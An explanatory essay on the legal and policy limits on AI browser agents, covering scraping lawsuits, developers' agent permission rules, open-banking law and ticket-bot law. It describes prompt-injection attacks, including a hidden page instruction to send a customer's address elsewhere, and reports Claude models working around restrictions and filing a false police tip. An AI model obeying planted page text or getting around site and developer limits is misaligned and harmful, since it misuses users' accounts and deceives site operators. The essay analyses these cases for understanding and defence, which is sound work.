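Ziff Davis, which publishes PCMag and other websites, tried to use section 1201 to enforce robots.txt. It argued that OpenAI had circumvented an access control by scraping pages that the file marked off-limits to crawlers. Judge Sidney Stein, of the federal district court in Manhattan, dismissed the claim on 15 December 2025. According to MLex's *US judge rules for OpenAI, says robots.txt files don't control access* (2025), he compared the file to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass, which doesn't control access to a lawn. A crawler can reach the page just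 by "impertinently disregarding the request", a phrase quoted in *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?* on Eric Goldman's blog.

Before the dismissal, Ziff Davis had asked to add allegations about industry practice, OpenAI's understanding of robots.txt and changes to its GPTBot crawler. Stein (2025) refused that request too in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*. His conclusion fits the wording of the robots.txt standard. The rest of the lawsuit, about copying the articles, could continue.

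The ruling covers only section 1201. A site could still use a Disallow line as evidence that a developer knew its program was unwelcome, which may matter for a contract or tort claim.

### Two rulings on the same bot filter

Google's SearchGuard, launched in January 2025 to keep automated programs out of its search results, is much more like a lock than robots.txt is. When a request comes from a source Google doesn't recognize, SearchGuard sends a challenge, a small script that requests information about the browser and the user. An ordinary browser returns the information without the user noticing, and a program that can't return it gets no results. Google alleged that SerpApi, which sells Google's search results to other businesses, got around this by making its queries look human and passed the proof of one solved challenge to browsers that had never solved one.

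Both Google and Reddit sued SerpApi over SearchGuard, and within eleven days in July 2026 two judges reached different results.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in California ruled against Google on 20 July. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* explains that Google had described its results as public information that only sometimes included copyrighted material. The judge permanently dismissed the claims about results with no copyrighted content. For results that did contain some, such as a licensed photo, Google had not shown that the photo's owner had authorized SearchGuard to protect it, but the judge let Google try again on that point.

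In August Google filed a narrower complaint, which dropped its arguments about Google Shopping and Maps and added details about its licenses (Rijo, 2026, *SerpApi asks judge to end Google's scraping case over three unseen contracts*). The judge dismissed that complaint too, on 9 November, and gave Google until 30 November to fix it before the dismissal became permanent. Schwartz (2026) notes in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* that the judge has never ruled that SerpApi's scraping is lawful.

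Reddit's suit, filed in New York in October 2025, named Perplexity, SerpApi and two other data companies. Reddit accuses them of taking its users' posts from Google's results because Reddit had blocked them from its own site. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that Perplexity's citations to Reddit rose fortyfold after Reddit told it to stop. According to Daring Fireball's *Reddit Files Lawsuit Accusing ‘Data Scraper’ Companies of Stealing Its Information* (2025), Reddit also published a test post that only Google's crawler could reach, and its contents appeared in Perplexity's results within hours. If that is accurate, it is strong evidence that Perplexity obtained the text through Google, but it doesn't show which company got past SearchGuard.

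On 31 July Judge Paul Engelmayer let most of Reddit's case proceed. SerpApi and Perplexity argued that SearchGuard can't control access to pages that any human can read. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the judge disagreed and compared SearchGuard to a door that uses facial recognition to open only for a home's residents. Reddit also did better than Google in arguing that SearchGuard had the copyright owners' authority. Reddit's users own their posts but license them to Reddit, and Reddit alleged that its contract with Google required protection against unauthorized access.

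Perplexity argued that it couldn't be liable for merely buying scraped data. But Reddit alleged that Perplexity had set the parameters of the searches and run the queries itself, and the judge found these allegations enough to support a claim that Perplexity had circumvented SearchGuard directly. Using another company's scraping tool may therefore not protect a developer from liability under section 1201.

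The two decisions conflict less than their results suggest. Both judges accepted that disguising a program as a person to get past a bot test can be circumvention, and both let a company sue even if it doesn't own the copyright. They were also ruling on the complaints, before anyone had to prove anything.

Reddit's case continues. On 28 August SerpApi filed antitrust counterclaims (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit faces antitrust counterclaims over $60m Google-only crawler deal*). SerpApi alleges that since July 2024 Reddit has sent Google a robots.txt file that permits crawling and everyone else one that forbids it. Google didn't launch SearchGuard until six months later, so SerpApi argues that Reddit's aim was commercial and had little to do with copyright. In November, Perplexity gave up on hiring a law firm that had once represented Reddit, according to Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In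 Reddit Data-Scraping Suit*.

### Could a shop use section 1201 against a customer's agent?

Suppose the kettle shop puts a bot test in front of its product pages and a browser agent gets past it. The shop might have a better claim under Section 1201 than Google, because it owns the photographs and descriptions on those pages and can authorize the test itself. Its claim would be weaker for the checkout page, which may contain only a form and a total, so the law could give the shop less control there than over its product pages.

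The facial-recognition comparison is also less helpful for agents. SearchGuard admits any human, so in the judge's comparison every human is a resident. A customer's agent is more like someone a resident has sent to fetch something, and Engelmayer had no reason to consider that case.

It is unclear who would be liable. The reasoning about Perplexity applies easily to a fetcher that runs queries from the developer's own servers. When the agent is in the user's browser, the user's computer answers the test. A court that borrowed the Ninth Circuit's reasoning from the Amazon case might treat the user as the one who circumvented the test, and the user could owe at least $200 for trying to buy a $45 kettle. A court would probably look for a way to avoid that result.

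The shop could instead accuse the developer of providing a circumvention tool. It would have to show that the tool was primarily designed for circumvention, had little other commercial use, or was marketed for circumvention. A general shopping agent doesn't meet any of these tests, but the law also covers a "component, or part" of a product, which might include a module that solves the puzzles used to detect bots.

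*MDY v. Blizzard*, the case about the program that played *World of Warcraft* in customers' accounts, is an uncomfortable precedent for developers. The Ninth Circuit also held that MDY had violated section 1201(a)(2), because the program evaded Blizzard's bot detector, which controlled access to parts of the live game. MDY was liable even though the players who used the program had infringed no copyright. Like Comet's users, those players had chosen the program and had their own accounts, although it is easier to bring such a claim against a program designed to avoid detection than against a browser.

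Critics think section 1201 should not apply to these disputes. SerpApi's general counsel, Chad Anson, argued that Congress wrote it to protect encrypted DVDs and software, and that platforms shouldn't be able to use it to block access to public pages. *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped* (Masnick, 2026) describes the lawsuits as part of an effort to charge for access to the open web, and criticizes Google's in particular because Google built its business on scraping.

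The statute's wording isn't limited to DVDs, so the history doesn't settle how broadly it applies. A stronger objection to a broad reading is that almost any site with a bot filter could turn an unwanted visit into a copyright violation, since nearly every web page contains copyrighted text or a picture. Gonzalez Rogers's requirement of a specific work and its owner's permission limits this somewhat, but a shop that takes its own photographs could easily meet both conditions. An agent that stops when it meets a bot test does not risk violating section 1201. It is less clear whether an agent violates it by asking its user to solve the test and then continuing.

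### Reddit's claims against Anthropic

Reddit took another approach in June 2025, when it sued Anthropic in a California state court over the use of Reddit posts to train Claude. All five of its claims rest on state law:

| Claim | What Reddit objects to | Harm it has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Scraping in breach of its user agreement | Damage caused by the breach |
| Unjust enrichment | Anthropic benefited from the posts without paying | A benefit unfairly kept at Reddit's expense |
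| Trespass to chattels | Bots used Reddit's servers without permission | Damage to the servers, impaired performance, or a real threat of either |
| Interference with contract | Scraping undermined Reddit's privacy promises to its users | A disrupted contract and resulting damage |
| Unfair competition | Anthropic allegedly misrepresented what it was doing | Lost money or property |

Anthropic argues that Reddit's suit is really a copyright dispute. Federal copyright law displaces state-law claims that protect equivalent rights, unless they include an extra element that makes them different in kind. Anthropic moved the case to federal court on that basis, but Judge Trina Thompson sent it back on 30 March 2026. She found that the claims went beyond copying to include "technical trespass and server impairment", according to her order as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Gets Anthropic AI Scraping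 Suit Sent Back to State Court* (2026).

Judge Thompson was deciding which court should hear Reddit's case against Anthropic, and Reddit still has to prove its allegations. *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026) makes her order sound more final than it was by reporting that she found Anthropic bound by Reddit's user agreement and cited 100,000 alleged bot visits.

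Anthropic raised the copyright argument again in state court. Miller (2026) reports in *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit* that the judge at an August hearing seemed receptive to Reddit's point about its users' privacy but did not indicate how he would rule.

Courts disagree most clearly about unjust enrichment. Thompson let Reddit's claim survive partly because Anthropic had allegedly bypassed technical safeguards, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026). Engelmayer dismissed Reddit's claim in New York because he didn't think the alleged circumvention made it different enough from a copyright claim. Stein dismissed Ziff Davis's claim as well. The theory would fit the kettle purchase poorly in any court, because the shop gets its full price and the developer benefits mainly from the user's subscription.

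Trespass to chattels means interfering with someone's movable property, in this case a server. California's Supreme Court limited it in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), where a former employee had sent mass emails to Intel's staff. Intel lost because the emails hadn't damaged its computers or slowed them down, and the court didn't count the time staff spent reading them.

An older case is closer to shopping agents. Bidder's Edge ran a site that let people compare auctions, and it sent eBay up to 100,000 requests a day, about 1.5% of eBay's traffic. In 2000 a federal court ordered it to stop, partly because other companies might do the same and together overload eBay's servers. An agent that makes 30 requests to buy a kettle would need more than 3,000 customers a day to reach that number, and servers have become far more powerful since then. Reddit says Anthropic made 100,000 visits in total to its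 site, which has more than 100 million daily users. Reddit will need evidence that those visits affected its servers, and a shop that sued over an agent would need the same kind of evidence. The shop would have a better chance against a badly designed fetcher that keeps repeating its requests than against one that loads a few pages.

### Booking.com and the customer's ticket

Booking.com was the defendant most like an agent developer, because it used Ryanair's site to serve its own customers. Travelers chose a flight on Booking.com, and a partner company bought the ticket in a password-protected part of Ryanair's website. Ryanair sent Booking.com letters telling it to stop, then sued under the CFAA in Delaware in 2020.

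According to *Ryanair v. Booking CFAA Trial Ends with Strangest Possible Outcome*, on Eric Goldman's blog, the judge threw out one claim before the trial because Booking.com had obtained only information that its customers had typed in themselves. That ruling helps an agent that enters a passenger's name and receives a ticket in that name, but it helps less if the agent also reads the customer's old orders.

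In July 2024 a jury found for Ryanair on the remaining claims and awarded it $5,000, the legal minimum. In January 2025 Judge William Bryson overturned the verdict because Ryanair hadn't proved that Booking.com had caused even that much loss. Cooley (2025), the law firm that represented Booking.com, called this a "decisive win", but the judge didn't hold that a company may use a partner to do what it may not do itself. Developers that rent browsers from other companies therefore can't rely much on the case.

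Ryanair appealed to the Third Circuit. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press filed a brief there that warned about the effect on journalists who collect data from websites, as it describes in *Ryanair DAC v. Booking.com* (2025).

A shop's chance of proving loss may depend on where it sues. In *Moxie v. Nielsen*, a competitor had allegedly bribed a pest-control company's staff for sales data. *Tenth Circuit Broadens CFAA 'Loss' Beyond Technological Harm* reports that the Tenth Circuit accepted more than $5,000 in investigation costs as a loss. A kettle shop in Utah that paid engineers $6,000 to trace an unidentified agent could cite that decision.

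### The legal theories compared

The table shows which legal claims could apply to each kind of visitor under American law. A claim that applies to a browser agent may still apply only to its user, not its developer.

| Theory | What the site must prove | Crawler | User-triggered fetcher | Browser agent | How firmly courts have decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFAA | Unauthorized access and $5,000 of loss | Probably not on public pages | Probably not on public pages | Probably not the developer if the agent runs on the user's device; unsettled if it runs on a server | Appeals rulings on public pages and one local agent, both at a preliminary stage |
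| Breach of contract | Agreement to the terms, a breach and damage | Yes, if its owner accepted the terms | Yes, if the developer or user accepted them | Yes, most easily against a logged-in customer | Firm on how people accept terms; largely untested for AI agents |
| Section 1201: ignoring robots.txt | That the file controls access to a copyrighted work | No | No | No | One district judge, who also refused an amended claim |
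| Section 1201: getting past a bot test | A test that guards a copyrighted work with its owner's authority, and circumvention | Yes, if it disguises itself to pass | Yes, if it disguises itself to pass | Possibly, but it is unclear who circumvents | Two district judges with different results, neither after a trial |
| Section 1201: providing a tool | A tool or part designed or marketed mainly for circumvention | Only the tool's provider | Only the tool's provider | Only if the agent or part of it is such a tool | An appeals ruling on a game bot; untested for AI agents |
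| Trespass to chattels | Damage to servers, impaired performance or a real threat of either | Yes, if the traffic is heavy enough | Rarely | Hardly ever for one errand | Firm in California on the need for harm; undecided in Reddit v. Anthropic |
| Unjust enrichment | A benefit unfairly kept at the site's expense | Possibly | Possibly, if the service reuses the copy | Unlikely for an ordinary purchase | Judges disagree on whether copyright law displaces it |
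| Interference with contract | A known contract, deliberate disruption and damage | Possibly, if it defeats the site's promises to users | Possibly, on the same ground | Possibly, if the developer induces customers to break the terms | Established as a claim; unsettled for AI developers |

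## What limits do agent developers set themselves?

An agent developer can stop its own agent at the kettle shop's checkout without a court order or a bot filter. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Perplexity all do this in some form, but their rules differ enough that buying one kettle for under $50 would go differently in each company's product.

### One errand in four products

ChatGPT can browse websites with a cloud browser, which runs on OpenAI's computers. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT asks the user for permission before it opens a new website, unless the user has changed that setting. When it reaches a shop's login page, a second AI model checks for signs of phishing, and the user then types the password into a separate form that ChatGPT's model can't see. ChatGPT asks for permission again before it pays.

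Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, could find the kettle but not buy it. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* bars Claude from making purchases or creating accounts, whatever permissions the user has given it. The developer is therefore forbidding something that both the customer and the shop may want. This rule seems to have become stricter, since eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* described a 2025 trial in which users could confirm purchases. The trial version blocked financial sites, but Claude now opens them if the user agrees, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*.

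Google's auto browse feature lets its Gemini model operate Chrome on the user's device. 9to5Google (2026) reported in January that users have to press the buy button themselves, or the post button when sharing something on social media. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* also lists accepting terms of service and creating an account among the steps that Gemini may hand back to the user. If the kettle shop later has to prove that a customer agreed to its terms, the customer's own click is better evidence than the agent's.

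Perplexity's Comet asks for explicit permission before it logs in or completes a purchase, according to *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant*, an article from India's institute of chartered accountants (ICAI). Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, also promised to show users "when the agent is active very clearly", LatestLY reported. Websites get no such notice, which was one of Amazon's complaints about Comet.

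| | ChatGPT cloud browser | Claude in Chrome | Gemini auto browse | Comet Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the rules | October 2026 | Permissions: August 2026. Safety page: as of November 2026 | As of August 2026 | Confirmations: November 2025 |
| Blocked sites | Some, for safety, security or compliance (July 2026 version) | Adult sites and known piracy sites | No category named | An employer can choose the sites |
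| Permission for each site | For every new site, by default | Depends on the mode; always for financial sites | For sites with highly sensitive financial or health data | Case by case, or "Always Allow" |
| Purchases | User confirms | Claude may not make them | User takes the last step | User gives permission |
| Posts and messages | User confirms messages | Depends on the mode | User confirms messages and presses the post button | User gives permission for sensitive actions |
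| Login | User fills in a separate form | User, or the password manager 1Password | User, or Google's password manager with permission | User gives permission |
| When a site refuses | The task may stop, and the user can open the page in person | Claude may not get past bot tests; the user must respect the site's terms | No rule given | Amazon alleges that Perplexity got around its block |

The "mode" in the Claude column determines whether Claude asks the user to approve each action, screens its own actions and pauses when it detects a risk, or skips approvals. The newer version of the extension's side panel uses the second option by default. Anthropic last updated these rules on 12 August, according to AI Toolbox's *Claude for Chrome* (2026).

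The developers have written least about what an agent should do when a site refuses it. OpenAI accepts that each website "ultimately decides whether to allow cloud browser traffic". That covers a technical block, but OpenAI's page doesn't mention bans that exist only in a site's terms of service. United's ban might be of this kind for an agent that its filters don't recognize. Anthropic leaves such bans to the user, who is responsible for obeying a site's terms, "including any restrictions on automated access".

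Gemini Spark, a Google agent that can use auto browse, may continue a task through a remote browser or another tool after the user stops it from browsing. To cancel the task completely, the user has to press a different stop button.

### Whose words should the agent obey?

A page can contain text from many people, some of whom may want to take control of an agent. This makes it risky for developers to solve the problem of refusals by having agents follow whatever rules they find on a page.

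An AI model receives the user's request and the page's contents together as text. The developer can mark which part came from the user, but the model may still follow an instruction in the page. Security researchers use the term "prompt injection" for planting an instruction to redirect a model in this way.

Suppose a shop's page for a kettle contains three instructions for AI agents. The first is to ask the customer before ordering, which is probably the shop's own rule, and an agent should follow it. The second is to add the five-year warranty to the basket, which could be the shop's sales trick or a joke in somebody's review. The third, in text hidden from human visitors, is to confirm the order by sending the customer's address to another site. All three come from the same web address, so an agent can't use it to tell who wrote each one. If the developer had its agent obey every instruction,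 anyone who can post a review could give it orders, but an agent that ignored them all would also ignore the shop's reasonable rule.

Developers mostly treat web content as untrusted. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* advises users to "treat website content as untrusted". Anthropic's list of prohibited actions includes "completing instructions from emails or web content", which, taken literally, would stop an agent from following the shop's request to ask the customer first. OpenAI's rule for websites that offer ChatGPT special tools is narrower. According to *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, a site's instructions "cannot authorize" ChatGPT to share information or take sensitive actions.

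That wording allows a better rule, under which text on a page could restrict an agent but never authorize it to do anything. Wrongly obeying an instruction to order a kettle spends the user's money, which is a more serious mistake than failing to buy one because of a false restriction. Restrictions could still do some harm. On a marketplace, one seller could write in a listing that agents may not look at competing offers, and a rival could post a review claiming that agents may not buy the first seller's kettle. So when an agent finds a restriction in the text of a page, the safest response is probably to stop and show it to the user.

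Models can't reliably tell a user's instructions from a website's text. In 2025 the browser company Brave reported that planted text could make Perplexity's browser, Comet, misuse accounts the user was logged in to, including Gmail. Perplexity tried to fix the flaw, but Brave later found that the fixes didn't hold. Brave suggested that browsers clearly separate the user's instructions from the website's contents when sending them to the model, but Willison wrote that this isn't so easy.

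### How often the attacks succeed

Attacks on Claude's Chrome extension succeed much less often than they did in 2025. In that year's trial, new safeguards cut the success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%, eWeek reported. Anthropic reports a rate below 0.08% for its current safeguards with Claude Opus 4.8. The two tests may have used different attacks, so the figures don't show exactly how much safer the extension has become.

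The remaining risk depends on how many agents an attacker can reach. If 0.08% of attacks succeed, someone who planted an instruction where 100,000 agents would read it could expect about 80 to follow it. Anthropic's test combined techniques already known to work, and the company warns that new ones may emerge. OpenAI and Google describe the same kind of attack in their help pages for these products but give no success rate, so users can't compare how well the products resist it.

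Even with a very low rate, a developer has good reason to keep some decisions away from the model. Google does this when identifying sensitive sites. According to its security rules, as quoted by 9to5Google, its software checks the address against a fixed list before the agent visits a site. Planted text can't change that list. Google is less definite about purchases, saying that the agent "will try to pause" before making one. It also lists completing a purchase without the user's permission as a mistake Gemini might make.

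### Where a site should put its rules

A site should likewise keep its permission rules where other people can't edit them. Someone who posts a review on the kettle shop's site can't change its robots.txt, its agent-permissions.json file or the headers its server sends with each page. The software around the model can then enforce a rule, such as a click limit in agent-permissions.json, if the developer builds the check and the rule is precise enough for ordinary software to apply.

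OpenAI's desktop app supports WebMCP, a proposed web standard that lets a site give agents a set of tools, such as one that searches the shop and one that updates the cart, so that the agent doesn't have to work out where to click. The kettle shop could offer those two and leave out a tool for placing orders. However, OpenAI notes that ChatGPT may still be able to use the page in the ordinary way when no suitable tool is available, so the shop can't rely on leaving out a tool to prevent agents from ordering.

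Putting a site's rules in a fixed location outside the page shows that the operator wrote them, but it doesn't protect users from a dishonest operator. The operator of a fake shop controls its headers, files and tools just as an honest operator does, and OpenAI warns that site tools bring their own risks of prompt injection and data theft. The user's limits therefore have to take priority whenever a site asks the agent to do more than the user requested.

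### What Claude did on real websites

In prompt injection, an outsider misdirects the agent, but an agent can also overstep a limit when nobody is attacking it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases from tests and use inside the company. Claude models had submitted a sensitive form, run commands on a server through a software flaw, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got around limits on Claude's own tool for fetching pages. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies in the United States. Anthropic notified the agencies, briefed the White House and judged that the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact".

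Anthropic calls most of this behavior "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes this explanation and adds that Anthropic is changing its training to make the behavior less likely.

An agent's persistence matters a great deal to site operators, because an error page or a login screen is also a restriction. People want agents that don't give up at the first broken link, but a developer that trains a model to overcome obstacles may also be training it to overcome operators' refusals. The model has to distinguish a page that failed to load from one the operator has closed, and only the developer can train it to do so.

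The case that drew the most attention occurred on 18 July, during an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 invented example tasks and performed them on randomly selected web pages. One page, from a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, had a form for tips. Claude filled it in and claimed to recall seeing someone near the scene who matched "the description", although the site contained no description of the killer. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But "the instructions did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

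Claude's instructions did not explicitly ban forms, but almost any person would have known that what it did was wrong. A developer can add that ban, but it can't list every harmful thing an agent might do on every website, so it also has to rely on the model's judgment.

The police site marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to detectives. The department learned of it only when Anthropic contacted them on 7 October, more than eleven weeks after the test. The department called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

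These events show how much a site depends on the developer's monitoring. The police had the false tip in their records, but nothing had alerted them that an AI model had written it. The events don't show how often a customer's agent misbehaves, because consumer products have protections that an automated test may lack. Google, for example, aims to have Gemini ask the user before it submits a web form, and the Philadelphia test had no user to ask.

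### How strong is the developer's claim to decide?

The best argument for letting developers set the limits is that only they can change how an agent behaves on every site at once. If Anthropic succeeds in training Claude to stop at restrictions, the change will protect small shops that have never written a rule or bought a bot filter. A developer can also limit an agent that runs on the user's own device, where a site may not be able to detect the agent. And because the developer's software has the user's request while the shop has only the order, the software can detect that the user didn't ask for a warranty.

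But developers also benefit when their agents can do more on more sites. OpenAI writes that it works with website operators to "expand access", and Meta kept Amazon's store in Muse after Amazon asked for its removal. Developers still have a reason to write careful rules, because they would lose customers over a stolen password or an unwanted order. Their incentive to protect the site is weaker, though. The agent asks for the user's agreement in most of the confirmations in the table and doesn't ask the site in any of them.

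A developer can loosen an agent's limits after a site has admitted it. In July 2026, OpenAI's cloud browser worked only on public pages and could not log in or pay, according to that month's version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. In its instructions for admitting the browser, OpenAI also told site owners that it could do neither "at launch". On 25 August OpenAI added logins, as Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* reported, and the browser now keeps the login session for later tasks. A shop that admitted the browser in July, expecting it to read only public pages, could find it inside customers' accounts by September under the same permission, without having made a new decision.

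Human supervision has also changed. OpenAI's earlier ChatGPT agent, which is no longer available, had a "watch mode" that required users to supervise it on certain sites, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*. The cloud browser can keep working after the user closes their computer, and it pauses when it needs a login, information or a confirmation. These pauses may prevent a mistaken payment, but they are less likely to catch a small misuse of a site that never triggers a confirmation request.

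A developer could also use its position to favor its partners. OpenAI's Instant Checkout let people buy from some merchants inside ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's release note, which Devicebase reproduces, ChatGPT ranked merchants partly by whether they supported Instant Checkout, along with factors such as price and quality. The ranking wasn't necessarily unfair, since an easier checkout also helps the buyer, but a shop that stayed out of the program could appear lower in the list for a reason unrelated to its products. Google developed its commerce protocol with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair and Target, according to Google's *The new era of browsing*. The protocol is open to others, but those companies helped shape it.

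The developers' terms weaken their claim further, because they make the user responsible for the results. Anthropic holds users responsible for everything Claude does in the browser on their behalf. Google does the same for Gemini's actions, "including mistakes and unexpected results like purchases", and warns that Gemini may add the wrong quantity of an item to the cart. If Gemini orders ten kettles instead of one and the user misses the error at checkout, the user will have to persuade the shop to take back the extra nine, even though Google chose the safeguards.

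## When has the law overruled the website or the user?

A website can usually turn an agent away, but lawmakers and regulators have made a few exceptions. European banks must let in software a customer has authorized, and in June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to let rival AI assistants back onto WhatsApp. Congress instead sided with ticket sellers, making it illegal to evade their limits.

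### European banks must admit a customer's software

People gave programs their bank passwords long before AI agents existed. In Germany, a company called Sofort let customers pay online shops from their bank accounts. The customer typed a PIN and a one-time code into Sofort's form, and Sofort's program used them to log in to the bank. German banks' standard terms banned this. In 2016 Germany's competition authority found the ban unlawful because it hindered rival payment services and wasn't part of a consistent approach to security. But the banks' associations had written the ban together, so the ruling is little help against a shop that writes its own ban on agents.

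The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), which has applied since January 2018, requires any bank that offers online payment accounts to let licensed or registered companies act for customers who consent. Some of these companies read accounts, for example to show a customer's balances from several banks in one app, and others start payments. The bank can't require these companies to sign a contract first, and it may refuse access only for documented reasons related to unauthorized or fraudulent use.

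Suppose the developer of an AI agent had such a license, and the user wanted to pay €45 for the kettle from a bank account:

1. The developer's server contacts the bank and presents a certificate that identifies the company and its license.
2. The bank asks the customer to prove who they are in two different ways, such as a password and a code from their phone.
3. The bank ties the customer's approval to the amount and the payee. If a malicious page makes the agent change either one, the approval no longer works.
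4. The bank handles the payment as it would if the customer had entered it.
5. If the customer later reports that they never authorized the payment, the bank normally has to refund it by the end of the next business day. It can then recover the money from the developer if the developer was at fault.

The bank asks the user directly, so it doesn't need the agent to prove what the user allowed. The second step has exceptions, including for small sums and trusted payees, and a customer can still approve a payment without reading the details. PSD2 requires these companies to have insurance or a similar guarantee so that they can pay compensation.

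The technical rules under PSD2 also distinguish between visits that a customer requests and visits that a program makes on its own schedule, a distinction that robots.txt can't express. A company may read an account whenever the customer actively asks for the information. Otherwise, it may do so at most four times a day unless the bank and the customer agree to more.

In 2023 the European Commission estimated that building the interfaces had cost banks about €2.2 billion, and the companies using them still complained that many worked badly. In November 2025 EU lawmakers reached a provisional agreement on rules to replace PSD2, including a dashboard where customers can see and withdraw the permissions they have given. PSD2 continues to apply until the new rules take effect.

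### The American version is stuck

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US financial reform law, gives consumers a right to their account data. It left the details to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which finished its rule only in October 2024. The table compares PSD2 with that rule, as the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* (2025) describes it.

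| | PSD2 | The 2024 American rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who must give access | Banks and others that offer online payment accounts | Banks with at least $850 million in assets, and some other companies |
| Who gets access | Licensed or registered companies with the customer's consent | Companies the customer authorizes, if they accept duties on disclosure and data security |
| What they can do | Read accounts and start payments | Obtain data, including 24 months of transactions |
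| Fee for basic access | None | None |
| Who pays for fraud | The bank refunds the customer, then recovers the money from whoever was at fault | No new rule |
| Status | In force | A court blocked enforcement in October 2025, and the CFPB is rewriting the rule |

Many Americans gave other companies access to their financial data before the rule. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that at least 100 million consumers had done so by 2024. Some of those companies still log in with the customer's password and copy the data, which adds security risks.

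Banks and financial technology companies mainly disagree about fees. JPMorgan Chase, which wanted to charge for data, found that customers making transactions accounted for only 13% of the data requests it received, according to PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (2026). That is a reasonable argument for sharing the cost or limiting automatic requests, as Europe does. But the other 87% may still have been useful to customers, since a budgeting app has to update balances while its user is doing something else. JPMorgan also reportedly planned its highest fees for payment companies, whose services compete with the cards that earn banks money. In September 2025 it agreed on prices with Plaid, a company that connects apps to bank accounts. Financial technology groups argue that the statute prohibits such charges.

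On 29 October 2025 Danny Reeves, a federal judge in Kentucky, stopped the CFPB from enforcing the rule against the banks that had sued. *Kentucky federal court enjoins CFPB from enforcing current 1033 final rule* (ABA Banking Journal, 2025) reports that he thought the CFPB probably lacked the power to ban fees and had failed to consider how the rule's provisions together increased security risks. His reading of who may receive the data matters more for AI agents. The Dodd-Frank Act defines a consumer to include an "agent" acting for an individual, and he took "agent" to mean someone with duties like a trustee's. On that reading, a developer couldn't claim a right to customers' data merely by calling its product an agent, and would probably have to accept a legal duty to put the customer's interests first.

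By then the CFPB had stopped defending its own rule. Its notice *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* (2025) reopened the rule for public comment, and in August 2026 the bureau sent a new proposal to the White House for review. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB sends new Section 1033 open banking proposal to OIRA for review* (2026) lists fees and the definition of a consumer's authorized representative among the questions the bureau had reopened. According to the article, many of the duties on both banks and data users will probably survive in some form.

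American banks decide for themselves what AI agents may do. In October 2026 JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, warned of "rogue agents" and ruled out letting outside AI agents move money or pay bills from customers' accounts. A European bank can also refuse an unlicensed agent, but it would need specific evidence to refuse a licensed company that uses AI. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect the American dispute to reach the courts.

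### Congress sided with ticket sellers

The Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016, or BOTS Act, lets the government enforce limits that ticket sites set. It covers public events at venues that hold more than 200 people. The act bans circumventing the technical measures that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted purchase limits or the order in which people may buy. It also forbids people to sell tickets obtained this way if they took part in the circumvention, could have controlled it, or knew or should have known about it.

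Sellers needed help enforcing their limits. Earlier in 2016, New York's attorney general had reported that one broker used software to buy 1,012 tickets to a U2 concert in a minute, although the limit was four. That limit was the only protection for fans who followed the rules and couldn't get a ticket. Congress could easily support it because it served other customers as well as the seller, which a rule protecting a shop's advertising does not.

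The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has rarely used the act. It brought its first three cases in January 2021, against ticket brokers in New York, and settled them for $31 million in penalties, of which the brokers had to pay only $3.7 million because they couldn't afford the rest. It brought two more in 2025. In one, it accuses Key Investment Group, a Maryland broker, of using thousands of Ticketmaster accounts to get around purchase limits, including 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert. In the other, it accuses Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation, of letting brokers exceed the limits because Ticketmaster also earned fees on the resales. If that is true, Ticketmaster had a reason not to enforce its own limits, and fans needed a regulator that could act against the company.

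The BOTS Act's main prohibition doesn't mention bots, so it also applies to a person using many phones. It doesn't ban an agent from buying two tickets for its user, but the agent may violate the act if it defeats a test that the seller uses to enforce a four-ticket limit, even though the user stayed within the limit. This is untested, because the FTC's cases have all been about bulk buying. The EU's version forbids traders to resell tickets to consumers if the traders got them by using automated means to get around a purchase limit, so it doesn't affect people who buy tickets for themselves.

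Members of Congress have proposed similar protection for toys and other retail goods more than once since 2018, but Congress has not passed it. Such a law would help a shop that has 50 discounted kettles and a limit of one per customer, but not one that has thousands in stock and just prefers human visitors.

### How Meta had to readmit its rivals

Competition law can also help users when a website blocks their agent, though only indirectly. A business can normally choose its partners, but a dominant company has less freedom, particularly if it uses its position in one market to exclude rivals from another.

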